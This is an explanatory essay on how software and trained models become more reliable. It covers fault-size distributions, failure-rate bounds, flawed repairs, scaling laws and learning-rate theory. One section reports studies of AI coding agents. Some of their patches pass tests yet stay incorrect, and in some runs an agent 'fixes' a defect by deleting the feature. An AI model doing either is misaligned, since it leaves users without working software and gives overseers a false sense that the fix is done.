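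Because N in the formula is the number of faults, developers can also gain reliability by making fewer mistakes. A tenfold cut in faults lowers the limit by one nine without any extra testing. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* describes an attempt to do this at IBM and elsewhere. Programmers reasoned as a group to show that each piece of code was correct, without running it, and a separate team then ran it for the first time. Testing found an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines, compared with 30 to 50 in ordinary code when testing begins. The true improvement may be smaller than tenfold, because Linger worked at the IBM centre that promoted the method and testing may not have found every error.

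The formula requires an estimate of N but no failure data, so a developer can apply it on the day of release. Bishop and Bloomfield tested it against several old records. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 known faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. Only one fell far short, and it came from a fault that a repair had introduced. Telephone-exchange software sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the predicted minimum, though this time dropped suddenly at points that seemed to coincide with new installations. A refined formula also used that software's initial failure rate, which was about one failure a day. It predicted the software's failure rates, down to about one a year, to within a factor of three.

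Two of the older records that Musa collected matched the predictions less well, and their average times between failures were sometimes below the predicted minimum. Bishop and Bloomfield blamed changing conditions of use, which is plausible, but the records don't include those conditions. Bishop and Bloomfield also didn't know how many faults these programs had, so they assumed 1.5 times the number found. This therefore tested whether the formula has the right shape more than it tested forecasts made at release.

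The formula also helps explain the command and control system in Littlewood's 2000 paper, whose failure rate fell more slowly than 1/t. Multiplying its failure rate by its total running time gives 22 after 40 failures, 42 after 80 and 71 after 130. If the rate had followed k/t, the product would have stayed constant. The product can rise for a while as testing reaches bands with more faults in them, but Bishop and Bloomfield's result means it can never exceed N/e. If their assumptions held and Littlewood's estimates were accurate, the system must have started with at least 190 faults, and testers had found at most 130 of them by the 130th failure.

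### When the decline is exponential after all

The k/t rule holds only when a program has many faults, with sizes spread over many powers of ten. Brady and colleagues expected the failure rate of a small program with only a few faults to fall exponentially, at a speed set by the size of those faults. They pointed to a similar contrast in biology, where the fitness of *E. coli* bacteria approached its limit roughly as 1/t over 10,000 generations, while the effect of defects in the genome of an RNA virus fell exponentially. They admitted that their simplified analysis might fit these data by luck.

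Equal faults also make the failure rate decline exponentially, as in the earlier example with 100 faults that each cause one failure per 1,000 hours. That program's expected failure rate equals Bishop and Bloomfield's limit after 1,000 hours of testing, but is only about a fiftieth of the limit after 6,900 hours. The number of bugs in Challet and Le Du's simulated program, whose parts were all alike, also declined exponentially in the long run. They thought real projects might follow a power law instead, because programmers vary very widely in how many changes they make to Linux and how many bugs they correct in Mozilla.

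A large program's failure rate can also fall exponentially for a while if there is a gap in its fault sizes. Suppose the program with 600 faults lacked the middle four bands and had only its 100 largest and 100 smallest faults. Its failure rate would be about 0.16 per hour after 100 hours of testing, 0.007 after 300 and 0.0006 after 500. After 1,000 hours it would fail once in 24,000 hours, a thousand times less often than the program without a gap. Over the next 99,000 hours the rate would fall by only about 10%, because the remaining faults are too small to appear in that time. Anyone who extrapolated from the early exponential decline would therefore expect far too low a failure rate.

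Adams's figures show no such gap, at least between 1.58 and 5,000 years. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, considered another possibility, that the logarithms of fault sizes follow a bell curve, which they thought could result from the way programs branch. There would then be a most common size, with fewer and fewer faults below it. Once testing had gone well past that size, the failure rate would fall faster than 1/t. Adams's counts for IBM products were still rising at the smallest size he measured, so any peak was at a size too small to show up in several years of reports from a very large number of customers.

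### New testers and new uses

All of these calculations treat fault size as fixed, but a fault's size depends on how people use the program. Brady and colleagues described a common experience in software companies. A team of testers makes rapid progress, then finds fewer and fewer bugs. When the company hands the "tested" program to somebody else, that person quickly finds several important ones.

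The first team's results were accurate for the way that team used the program. Its members knew some features better than others and seldom touched certain parts. A fault in those parts might cause one failure per million hours for them and one per ten hours for the newcomer. Testing removes only the faults that make tests fail, and the rest stay in the program. Brady and colleagues called this a version of Murphy's law.

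In the example with 600 faults, the first 1,000 hours of testing reveal about 225 faults and the next 9,000 only about 100. A new tester who spent 1,000 hours on an untested part of the program with a similar set of faults would find about 225. In practice, testers' work overlaps, so the gain is usually smaller. The gain is still a good reason to have several people test at the same time, as Brady and colleagues recommended, rather than one after another.

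By the same reasoning, a component that seldom runs contributes as much to a program's failure rate as one of the same quality that runs every time. Suppose the first component runs once in every n tests. After t tests it has run only t/n times, so when it does run, it fails at a rate of about k/(t/n), which is n times the rate of the second component. But it runs only 1/n as often, so the two factors of n cancel. If customers then start using the first component every time the program runs, its contribution becomes n times as large.

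In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) calculated how much the upper limit on a program's failure rate can change when the program is used differently. He assumed that each fault lies in one section of code, that any line is equally likely to contain one, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its section runs. In a simple program that chooses between two branches of equal length, testers might send 99% of runs down one branch. If customers then use both branches equally, the limit rises seventeenfold. If the testers had used both equally, no change in how customers used the program would have raised the limit.

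Bishop then used a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. He ran it 10,000 times with sensor readings mostly near the middle of their range, then with readings mostly at the extremes, and recorded how often each section of code ran. A program tested on the middle readings and then used on extreme ones would have a failure limit 346 times higher, a loss of two and a half nines. After testing on evenly spread readings, changing the readings raised the limit by at most about 20%.

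He also measured the sizes of 12 known faults in the program under each set of readings and used them to calculate how the failure rate would have fallen during testing. When he switched from middle readings to evenly spread ones, the failure rate rose sharply but stayed below the predicted limit. For a second program, which the European Space Agency used to calculate the performance of antennas, he predicted that the limit would rise by 10% after one change of use and almost fourfold after the opposite change. The failure rate fell after the first change, which is consistent with the theory because it predicts only an upper limit. These results come from only two programs. Bishop suggested supplementing realistic tests with tests for the sections of code that seldom run.

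If the new use stays the same and programmers keep repairing faults, the failure rate eventually falls back below N/(e·t), but users encounter more failures until then. Attackers are an extreme case of new users, because they look for inputs that make a program fail.

### Tests aimed at rare faults

Testers can also change fault sizes on purpose. If the company with the payroll program sets the computer's clock to 29 February, it finds the leap-day fault in one run instead of waiting up to four years. For finding this fault, one such test is equivalent to 1,461 daily runs. The k/t rule still applies to exposure in ordinary use, but the company has obtained that exposure with very little testing.

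This works because somebody suspected that leap days might cause trouble. To find a fault that nobody suspects, testers have to try a wide range of unusual inputs, most of which work correctly. According to Brady and colleagues, if a program divides cleanly into K equal parts, t tests of one part improve that part as much as Kt tests spread over the whole program. This cuts the testing needed for customers who use only that part by a factor of K, but the other parts don't improve.

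Cobb and Mills argued that testers often aim at the wrong faults. Many companies design tests to go through every path in the code, and such tests are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does. Tests that imitate customers find faults in proportion to how often they cause failures. Using Adams's figures, Cobb and Mills calculated that repairing the next fault found by imitating customers lengthens the time between failures about 21 times as much as repairing the next one found by going through every path.

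That advantage is greatest while the large faults are still in the program. For the mix of faults that would remain in Adams's products after they gained the first nine, a similar calculation gives a factor of about four. Imitating customers is therefore the best way to gain the first nine or two. Tests of unusual cases become relatively more useful later, when ordinary use would take years to reveal the next fault.

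Companies can also reuse code that has already run for a long time in other products. If a library has run for a million hours elsewhere, a new product benefits from those hours as long as it uses the library in a similar way. Brady and colleagues pointed out that most of the failures then come from the new code written around the library, which starts with no hours of use.

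## Repairs that fail or break something else

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that programmers repair every fault correctly on the first attempt. But some repairs leave part of the fault in place, and others add a new one. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of security flaws that took several patches to fix, describes a repair that added a check on device names. The check rejected most valid names, which created a new security flaw that needed another patch.

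### When new faults balance repairs

Let N be the number of faults in a program, R the number of repairs per month and F the number of new features per month. If the average repair removes r faults and adds b, and the average feature adds c, then

dN/dt = cF − (r − b)R.

The fault count stops changing when features add faults as fast as repairs remove them, which happens when cF = (r − b)R. It tends to settle at that point because R rises with N. A program with more faults fails more often, so programmers make more repairs.

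Suppose a program starts with 1,000 faults, each causing a failure about once every 20 months, and programmers attempt a repair after every failure. One repair in five either leaves the fault in place or replaces it with another, so the average repair lowers the count by 0.8. New features add ten faults a month. In the first month, about 50 repairs remove 40 faults, so the count falls by about 30. Once the count is down to 250, the program fails 12 or 13 times a month, and repairs remove about ten faults, as many as the new features add, so the count stops falling.

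The count is about 710 after one year and 320 after five. The failure rate never falls tenfold (one nine), however long the work continues. The table shows results for other shares of bad repairs.

| Share of bad repairs | First nine if no features are added | Faults left in the long run if features add ten a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 months | 200 |
| 20% | 58 months | 250 |
| 40% | 77 months | 333 |

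New features stop the decline in failure rates, whereas bad repairs alone only slow it, provided that the average repair removes more faults than it adds.

Real faults differ in how often they cause failures, so repairs can make a program less reliable for a while even if the number of faults falls. Suppose each repair removes a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 hours, but one repair in five adds a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 hours. On average, a repair then adds 20 times as much to the failure rate as it removes. The new fault will probably cause a failure within a few thousand hours, and programmers can then remove it, but until then users see more failures. This risk is greater late in a program's life, when each remaining fault rarely causes a failure.

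Brady and colleagues used a similar balance for harmful mutations in a population. If a mutation arises with probability μ per generation and natural selection removes it in proportion to the harm it does, E, its frequency settles at μ/E. Mild mutations therefore become more common than severe ones. By the same reasoning, if new features add equal numbers of large and small faults, faults that are ten times smaller end up ten times as common. But they also take ten times as long to accumulate, so the full harm from adding features may not appear for years.

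### How often repairs go wrong

Brady and colleagues, citing Adams's study of IBM products, mention a version of their equation in which an average of only 0.85 faults are removed per failure. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate by about 18%, but the limit still falls as 1/t.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Programmers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

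Other estimates vary, partly because researchers count different things. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a software-measurement specialist, that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and more than 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of all changes to the Firefox browser introduced new bugs despite automated tests and code review. That figure covers new features as well as repairs, and it excludes bugs that nobody found or traced to a change.

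*The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 45.7% for incomplete bug fixes in Apache projects. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary repairs because the researchers studied only the small minority of bug reports already linked to the change that caused the bug. It also doesn't match their counts of 789 incomplete changes among 2,428 reports, which would give 32%.

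If each bad repair leaves the number of faults unchanged, programmers need about 8% more repairs to remove the same number of faults when 7% of repairs are bad, and 32% more when 24.4% are bad. These increases are modest, and they don't make each nine harder to reach than the last unless the share of bad repairs rises as the remaining faults get rarer. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of fixes for concurrency bugs were incorrect, which suggests that the share might rise. These bugs are often rare and hard to reproduce because they cause failures only when activities running at the same time happen in a particular order.

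### Repairs written by AI

AI coding agents now write many repairs, and a repair that passes its tests may still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of AI-written patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real programming problems, were incorrect. This figure is an extrapolation from patches that behaved differently from the human repair. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) evaluates about 320 security patches that language models wrote for Java programs. About half neither removed the flaw nor kept the program working, and 10.3% passed every functional test but left the flaw open to attack.

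An agent can also remove a fault by deleting the feature that contains it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 defective pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Working alone, the model Sonnet 5.5 eliminated the defect in 72% of 125 runs but properly repaired it in only 46%. In 31 runs it deleted the feature. When the researchers gave it findings from an outside check, the share of proper repairs rose to 90%.

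Comparisons with human programmers give mixed results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of accepted pull requests from agents needed a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company and found no disproportionate rise in fixes after AI-written changes, once it accounted for programmers being busier. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed 1.1% of changes by the agent Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human changes.

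*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as human ones, or less often. But the agents' most common type of work was documentation, which carries little risk of breaking a program. The method for tracing bugs to their origin was also weak, because only 39% of the changes it flagged in an earlier evaluation had introduced a bug. None of these four comparisons is limited to bug fixes. Even if agents introduce no more bugs per change than people, they can add more bugs per month by making more changes.

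Even repairs that a project's maintainers accept can fail or introduce new problems. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems it flagged were awkward code that could cause trouble later, and a smaller number were bugs, often severe ones. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents had written 30 accepted fixes to make programs faster, but nine of them brought no significant gain or slowed the program down.

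Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests for repairs and new features, taken from the histories of real projects. Each agent had to build on its own earlier code, and hidden tests checked the result after every request. In 23% to 43% of attempts at a series, depending on the model, a later change broke a test that had passed. If the risk was equal at every step, that is roughly a 1% to 3% chance per request.

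The researchers then told the agents whenever a request had failed and let them try once to fix it. The share of series that ended with working code rose from 51% to 59% on average. But the share in which something that had worked broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Further attempts helped less and less. For two models, repeating the message over eight rounds raised the share of mistakes repaired from 30% to between 54% and 59%, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. Telling the models once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling them over three rounds only that something was wrong.

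Undetected mistakes also made later work less reliable. Cuadron and Gupta found that the odds of failing a request roughly doubled with each additional mistake in the code it built on. This was partly because the requests that followed a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the human developers' code. In the balance equation, c therefore grows with N, so the fault count settles at a higher level, or keeps growing if new faults multiply faster than programmers can remove them.

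### Why rare faults can be hard to diagnose

Before repairing a fault, a programmer usually tries to reproduce the failure it causes. That is easy if the failure happens every few minutes, but one that happens once per 1,000 hours may not recur for weeks. Checking the repair is also slow, because even if it didn't work, there is a 5% chance that the program will run for 3,000 hours without the failure returning. A reproducer, which triggers the fault on demand, avoids both delays.

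Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, examined 200 such bugs in the core of the operating system. Only 7.5% of the bug reports included a reproducer. The virtual machines used by Syzbot, the leading automated tester for Linux, could not trigger 45% of the bugs because these depended on particular hardware or settings. Of the 85 bugs whose discovery the researchers could trace, people found about two-thirds without automated tools.

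The concurrency bugs lasted an average of 1,258 days from introduction to repair, compared with 765 days for Linux bugs in general. Their repairs were also larger, changing an average of 3.3 functions instead of 2.0 and adding 21 lines of code instead of 11. A programmer making such a repair has to understand how several pieces of code interact, which may explain why so many concurrency fixes are wrong.

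This is only indirect evidence that later bugs take more work. A bug's lifetime includes the years before anybody notices it, and a longer repair doesn't necessarily take more hours to write. Concurrency bugs are also difficult because of how they arise, whereas some rare faults are simple. Most programmers would recognize the cause of the payroll program's leap-day failure from its date, for instance. To show that repairs get harder as reliability improves, researchers would need to record both the size of each fault and the hours spent on it, and none of these figures includes both.

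### Repairing a trained model

Developers can seldom fix a trained model by correcting a line of code. Instead, they can retrain it on a larger or corrected set of examples, or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set chosen for the purpose. They can also edit it directly, by calculating a change to some of its internal numbers that should alter one particular answer.

All three methods can affect answers that were already right, because the same internal numbers help produce many answers. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the average error over a set of examples, and some answers can get worse even as the average improves. A direct edit changes fewer numbers, but it may still affect answers to unrelated questions, and it may not work when the same question is worded differently.

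Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) note in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that an updated model can fail on inputs its predecessor handled. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. If the old model answers 90% of test questions correctly and the new one 92%, the new model may have kept every correct answer and gained two points, or it may have lost eight points and gained ten. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the old model would be right and the new one wrong on 7.2% of all questions, and users who relied on the old model's answers to those questions would find the new model worse.

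Retraining can also fail more drastically, by producing a model that doesn't work properly. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data, and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times, varying only random choices such as the order of the examples. With one model and 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 97%, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several scored close to chance. Another training setup that never failed on one task failed in most runs when the researchers adapted it to a related task.

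If one training run in five fails, a developer who tests each run and discards the failures pays for 1.25 runs on average to get one good model. Failures are more dangerous when a company retrains automatically for each customer and nobody checks the result. Choi and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found none that reported how often training failed. The largest model in their experiments had 14 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, so the failure rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

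### Catching regressions before release

Programmers catch many of these problems by running a full set of automated tests after every change, so a repair that breaks something the tests cover does not reach users. Brady and colleagues thought this kept their equation for perfect repair approximately correct, since programmers could quickly remove new bugs in the parts of a program they had already tested.

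*Between the Commits* (2026) describes a program written entirely by AI. Tests revealed errors in 15 of 105 episodes of code writing, and the AI corrected all of them before saving the change to the project's permanent record. Eight of the 15 were errors in the tests themselves. *TDAD* (2026) presents a tool that tells an agent which tests a change might affect. In one experiment, the agent became more cautious and submitted no repair in 26% of cases, up from 14%, but the share of problems it solved fell only from 31% to 29%.

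Tests offer little protection for cases they don't cover. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) reports that repairs to one part of Jupyter, a programming platform made of many connected parts, sometimes broke another part in ways the existing tests didn't cover. Nearly half the accepted fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* changed how the program behaved on inputs their tests did not reach. Regression tests are therefore best at catching large new faults in familiar parts of a program, and small faults elsewhere can still accumulate.

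Developers of trained models can use the same defence by running each new version on questions that the old one answered correctly. One round of training can also remove a whole class of errors, which a programmer's single repair seldom does. If a model misreads sevens written with a crossbar, a few hundred examples may correct the mistake for thousands of different handwritings. After retraining, though, developers have to gather new evidence that the model is reliable, because any earlier evidence came from the old version.

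Whether repeated updates keep lowering the failure rate depends on how much each one breaks. Suppose every update corrects a fraction g of the cases the model gets wrong and breaks a fraction h of those it gets right. The failure rate settles at h/(g + h), where each update breaks as many cases as it corrects. If an update corrects 60% of the wrong cases and breaks 2% of the right ones, the rate settles at about 3%. For the rate to settle at one failure in 1,000 cases, an update that corrects 60% of the wrong cases could break only about one in 1,700 of the right ones. A regression test with 1,000 cases that the old model got right would miss a loss that small more often than not.

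## How a model's error falls as it is trained

Retraining changes many of a model's answers at once, so developers can't follow its progress fault by fault as they can with ordinary software. Instead, they usually plot a learning curve, which shows how the model's error on examples kept out of training changes with the amount of data or computing used to train it.

The error on such a graph is often a loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 99% gives 0.01.

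### Loss, errors and serious failures

Loss and error rate can change independently. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and always gives the right one a probability of 60%. It makes no errors, because it picks the more probable label, but its loss is 0.51. If further training raises the probability to 99%, the loss falls about fiftyfold while the error rate stays at zero. But if the probability of the right label rises from 49% to 51%, a wrong answer becomes right and the loss hardly changes.

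An average loss also depends mostly on the hardest predictions. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of the Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Most tokens had a loss close to zero, and the average came mainly from tokens to which the models had given probabilities of roughly 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,000. A falling average therefore gives little information about how often a model gets easy questions wrong, and those errors matter most when reliability is high.

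Serious failures can become more common even as the overall error rate falls. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers in a million, ten of which could kill somebody. If a new version gives 5,000 wrong answers in a million, twenty of which could kill somebody, it has half the error rate but twice the rate of serious failures. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argued in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average benchmark accuracy measures a system's capability, not its reliability. They would also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and declining to answer as a success when the system recognizes that it lacks the evidence. The same outputs can therefore have several failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure, and each rate has its own learning curve.

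### The power law

Many learning curves roughly follow the formula

error = E∞ + A × x^(−α),

where x is the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the amount of compute, and A is a constant. E∞ is the error floor. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks.

Some floors come from the test itself. *Humans are very reliable agents* points out that a handful of the 10,000 images in the standard test of handwritten digits are ambiguous. No amount of training will make a model read all of these correctly. A floor can also make a steep decline in the rest of the error look small. If the floor is 1% and the rest of the error falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the total only falls from 2% to 1.1%.

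*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) collected exponents from early studies. For a large language model, α was 0.095 for data. Ten times as much text lowered the loss from about 3.4 to 2.8, which raised the typical probability the model gave the right next token from about 3% to 6%. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data. In machine translation, α was between 0.35 and 0.48, depending on the languages, so halving the loss takes only four to seven times the data. Michaud and colleagues tested seven Pythia models and measured an α of 0.083 for the number of parameters in the six smaller ones. The largest did not fit the curve.

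These exponents are all for loss, and the exponent for wrong answers may be larger or smaller. Sorscher and colleagues suggest, as a rough figure, that cutting the error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data. If error kept falling as the same power of the data, with no floor, cutting it tenfold (adding one "nine" of reliability) would take nearly 500,000 times as much data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the exponent instead of just measuring it. Their paper, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, starts from two properties of the text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The next token also becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is available, and with n preceding tokens the avoidable part of the uncertainty falls as n^(−γ).

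With P tokens of training text, chance alone produces correlations of about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn a connection at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If we put this distance into n^(−γ), the loss above the floor falls as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of AI-written short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Their formula closely matched the learning curves of models they trained from scratch on each collection. It applies when data are the only limit and the model quickly learns the patterns within its usable distance. Both collections are small compared with the text used to train commercial models. If the result also holds for those models, the exponent is a property of the text, and developers would need different data to get a steeper curve.

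### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues explained the power law differently. They supposed that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. Adding two numbers could be one such skill, and knowing the capital of France another. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently needed ones first. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word counts, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. The k-th most common skill is needed with probability

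p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

If lacking any skill adds the same loss each time that skill is needed, a model with the n most common skills has a loss above the floor proportional to the sum of p_k over the rarer skills. That sum falls as n^(−α). If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's parameter count, so the loss above the floor falls as the parameter count to the power −α.

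Suppose a model needs τ (tau) examples that use a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the model learns the n most common skills, where D × p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls with data as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to say whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, which made the hundredth most common subtask about 600 times rarer than the most common one. The network's performance on each subtask improved abruptly once it had enough data or parameters, with the more common subtasks generally improving first. The average over all subtasks followed a smooth power law. A user who needs only a few skills may therefore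 see failures nearly disappear at some point in training while the average over all subtasks hardly changes.

A model's unlearned skills are like a mixture of software faults of different sizes, where the size of a skill is how often it is needed. After t tests, most faults much larger than 1/t are gone, and after D examples, a model has learned most skills needed more often than about τ/D. In both cases, the remaining error is the combined size of the faults or unlearned skills below that threshold.

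The curves differ because the number of small faults differs. Under the k/t rule, each tenfold band of fault sizes contains the same number of faults. If α is 0.083, as in the Pythia models, each band of skills contains about 8.4 times as many as the band above. Each band therefore matters almost as much in total as the one above it, so ten times the data removes only about 16% of the loss above the floor. Reducing that loss tenfold would take about 11 trillion times the data, while a tenfold reduction under the k/t rule takes ten times the testing.

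Learning a skill differs from fixing a software fault in other ways. A programmer can repair a fault after a single failure, but a model may need many examples to learn a skill. A model also has limited capacity, and once it is full, more data can't teach it more skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that real skills probably depend on one another and that larger networks learn more from each example. Their formula includes neither effect. Finally, a skill's frequency is measured in the training text, while a fault's size depends on how people use the software. A skill that is rare on the internet may be one a tax accountant needs every day.

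The evidence that language models learn in this way is weak. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's successful predictions and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same internal mechanism. The size of the groups fell as a power of their rank, with a measured exponent of −1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2, and a predicted exponent of −1.08. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than at one, so if the theory is right, predicting each of those tokens must depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

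*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that positions also follow Zipf's law when a program plays the board games Connect Four and Pentago. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) showed that the exponent depends on how long each further skill takes to learn. If a skill's frequency falls as its rank to the power −1.5, the exponent for training steps is 0.5 when every skill takes equally long, but 0.33 when learning n skills takes time proportional to n^1.5. A power law in the error doesn't by itself prove that skills follow Zipf's law. Cagnetta and colleagues explained theirs by the length of context the model can use, and cite experiments in which a power law appeared although the artificial data had no obvious one.

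### When error falls exponentially

Suppose a factory accepts parts wider than some limit, and a program has to learn the limit from labelled examples. If the parts can have any width, the examples show only that the limit lies between the widest rejected part and the narrowest accepted one. After n random examples, about one new part in n falls into this gap, so the error falls as 1/n, and each extra nine of accuracy takes ten times as many examples in total as the one before.

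Now suppose widths come only in whole millimetres. Once the program has been trained on a rejected 24 mm part and an accepted 25 mm part, it will never make another mistake. If each of these widths makes up 1% of parts, the chance that at least one is still missing after n examples is roughly 2 × 0.99^n. This chance falls tenfold with every 229 more examples, so the expected error falls exponentially.

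*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves that these two rates and a third are the only ones possible in problems with two labels and no noise. Here the rate is the best that a learner can guarantee whatever the distribution of inputs, given a class of possible rules, one of which fits the data perfectly or as closely as one likes. The result applies to every class with more than two rules.

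| Best guaranteed rate | Example | Examples needed for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a limit in whole millimetres | a fixed number |
| 1/n | a limit at any width | nine times the total so far |
| Arbitrarily slow | any rule whatever | no guarantee |

The condition for each rate can be stated as a game. An opponent presents inputs one at a time and declares each of the learner's guesses wrong, but the opponent's answers must always fit some rule in the class. If widths can take any value, the opponent can go on forever by choosing a new width inside the gap each time. If widths are whole millimetres, the gap contains only finitely many widths once the opponent has accepted any part, so the opponent eventually runs out.

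The best rate is exponential if the opponent has no strategy for continuing the game forever whatever answers the inputs receive. If the opponent has such a strategy, the best rate depends on a harder version of the game, which has one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, with every combination of answers remaining possible. The rate is 1/n if the opponent can't win the harder version. If the opponent can win it, there is no guarantee of how fast the error falls.

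An exponential rate can be very slow, because its speed depends on the distribution of inputs. If 24 mm and 25 mm parts each made up one in a million, each tenfold cut in error would take 2.3 million examples instead of 229. When a model has to learn thousands of such rules, and the examples that settle some rules are much rarer than those that settle others, its error follows the same mixture of exponentials that produces a power law in software. The rate also depends on the learning method. Bousquet and colleagues showed that for some classes of rules, a learner that picks any rule that fits the data can be arbitrarily slow, even though a better method learns exponentially fast.

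*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extended the result to any fixed number of labels. When the data contain noise, even the best rule makes some errors, so researchers measure how far a learner's error rate exceeds that of the best rule. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) proved that the best guaranteed rate for this excess error is exponential for a finite class of rules. For an infinite class, it is slightly slower than exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the same two games. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) found that for learners that only minimise training error, the possible rates are exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

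A model's error can fall exponentially even with noisy labels if the classes are clearly separated. In *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2017) considered a learner that estimates a score for each input, positive for one label and negative for the other. They assumed that no input has a near 50% chance of getting either label, so the best possible score is always at least δ away from zero. For instance, if people mislabel 10% of photographs at random, δ is 0.8. The learner chooses the right label every time if its scores are on the correct side of zero, even if they aren't exact.

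The probability that the learner has not yet reached this point falls exponentially with the number of examples, even though the loss, which depends on the exact scores, falls slowly. The error itself approaches the floor of 10% in the photograph example, because the test labels contain mistakes too. The result requires a method that can represent a good enough score function, and the exponential decline starts only after a minimum number of examples. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved this result for kernel methods, which are easier to analyse than large neural networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (2018) proved a similar result for other kinds of loss, including the logistic loss, in the final phase of training.

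In nearly all photographs, whether an object is a car or a pedestrian is probably far from a coin toss. The theorem requires this of every input, though, and a pedestrian half hidden by rain at night may well be an exception. Under a weaker assumption that allows a small share of ambiguous inputs, the error can still fall fast, but Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues no longer obtain an exponential rate.

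### Choosing the examples

Most random examples give a model little new information. In the factory, a part far wider than the limit adds none. If the program can choose which parts somebody labels, it can sort 1,000 unlabelled parts by width, request a label for the middle one, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat. This locates the limit among 1,000 parts with about ten labels, and among a million with about twenty. The error falls exponentially with the number of labels, but still only as 1/n with the number of parts collected, n.

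Sorscher and colleagues found a similar effect when they discarded training examples that already had labels. They trained a network briefly, used it to rank the examples by difficulty, and then trained a new network on only the hardest ones. In a simple mathematical model with a perfect ranking, the error fell at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. This works only if the developer keeps a smaller and smaller share of the data as the dataset grows. When the share stayed fixed, the error soon went back to falling as a power law.

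The ranking also has to be nearly perfect. Sorscher and colleagues measured its quality by the angle between the rule used for ranking and the true rule. At an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brought no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit was 46%. If data are scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, because a model that hasn't learned the basics gains little from hard ones.

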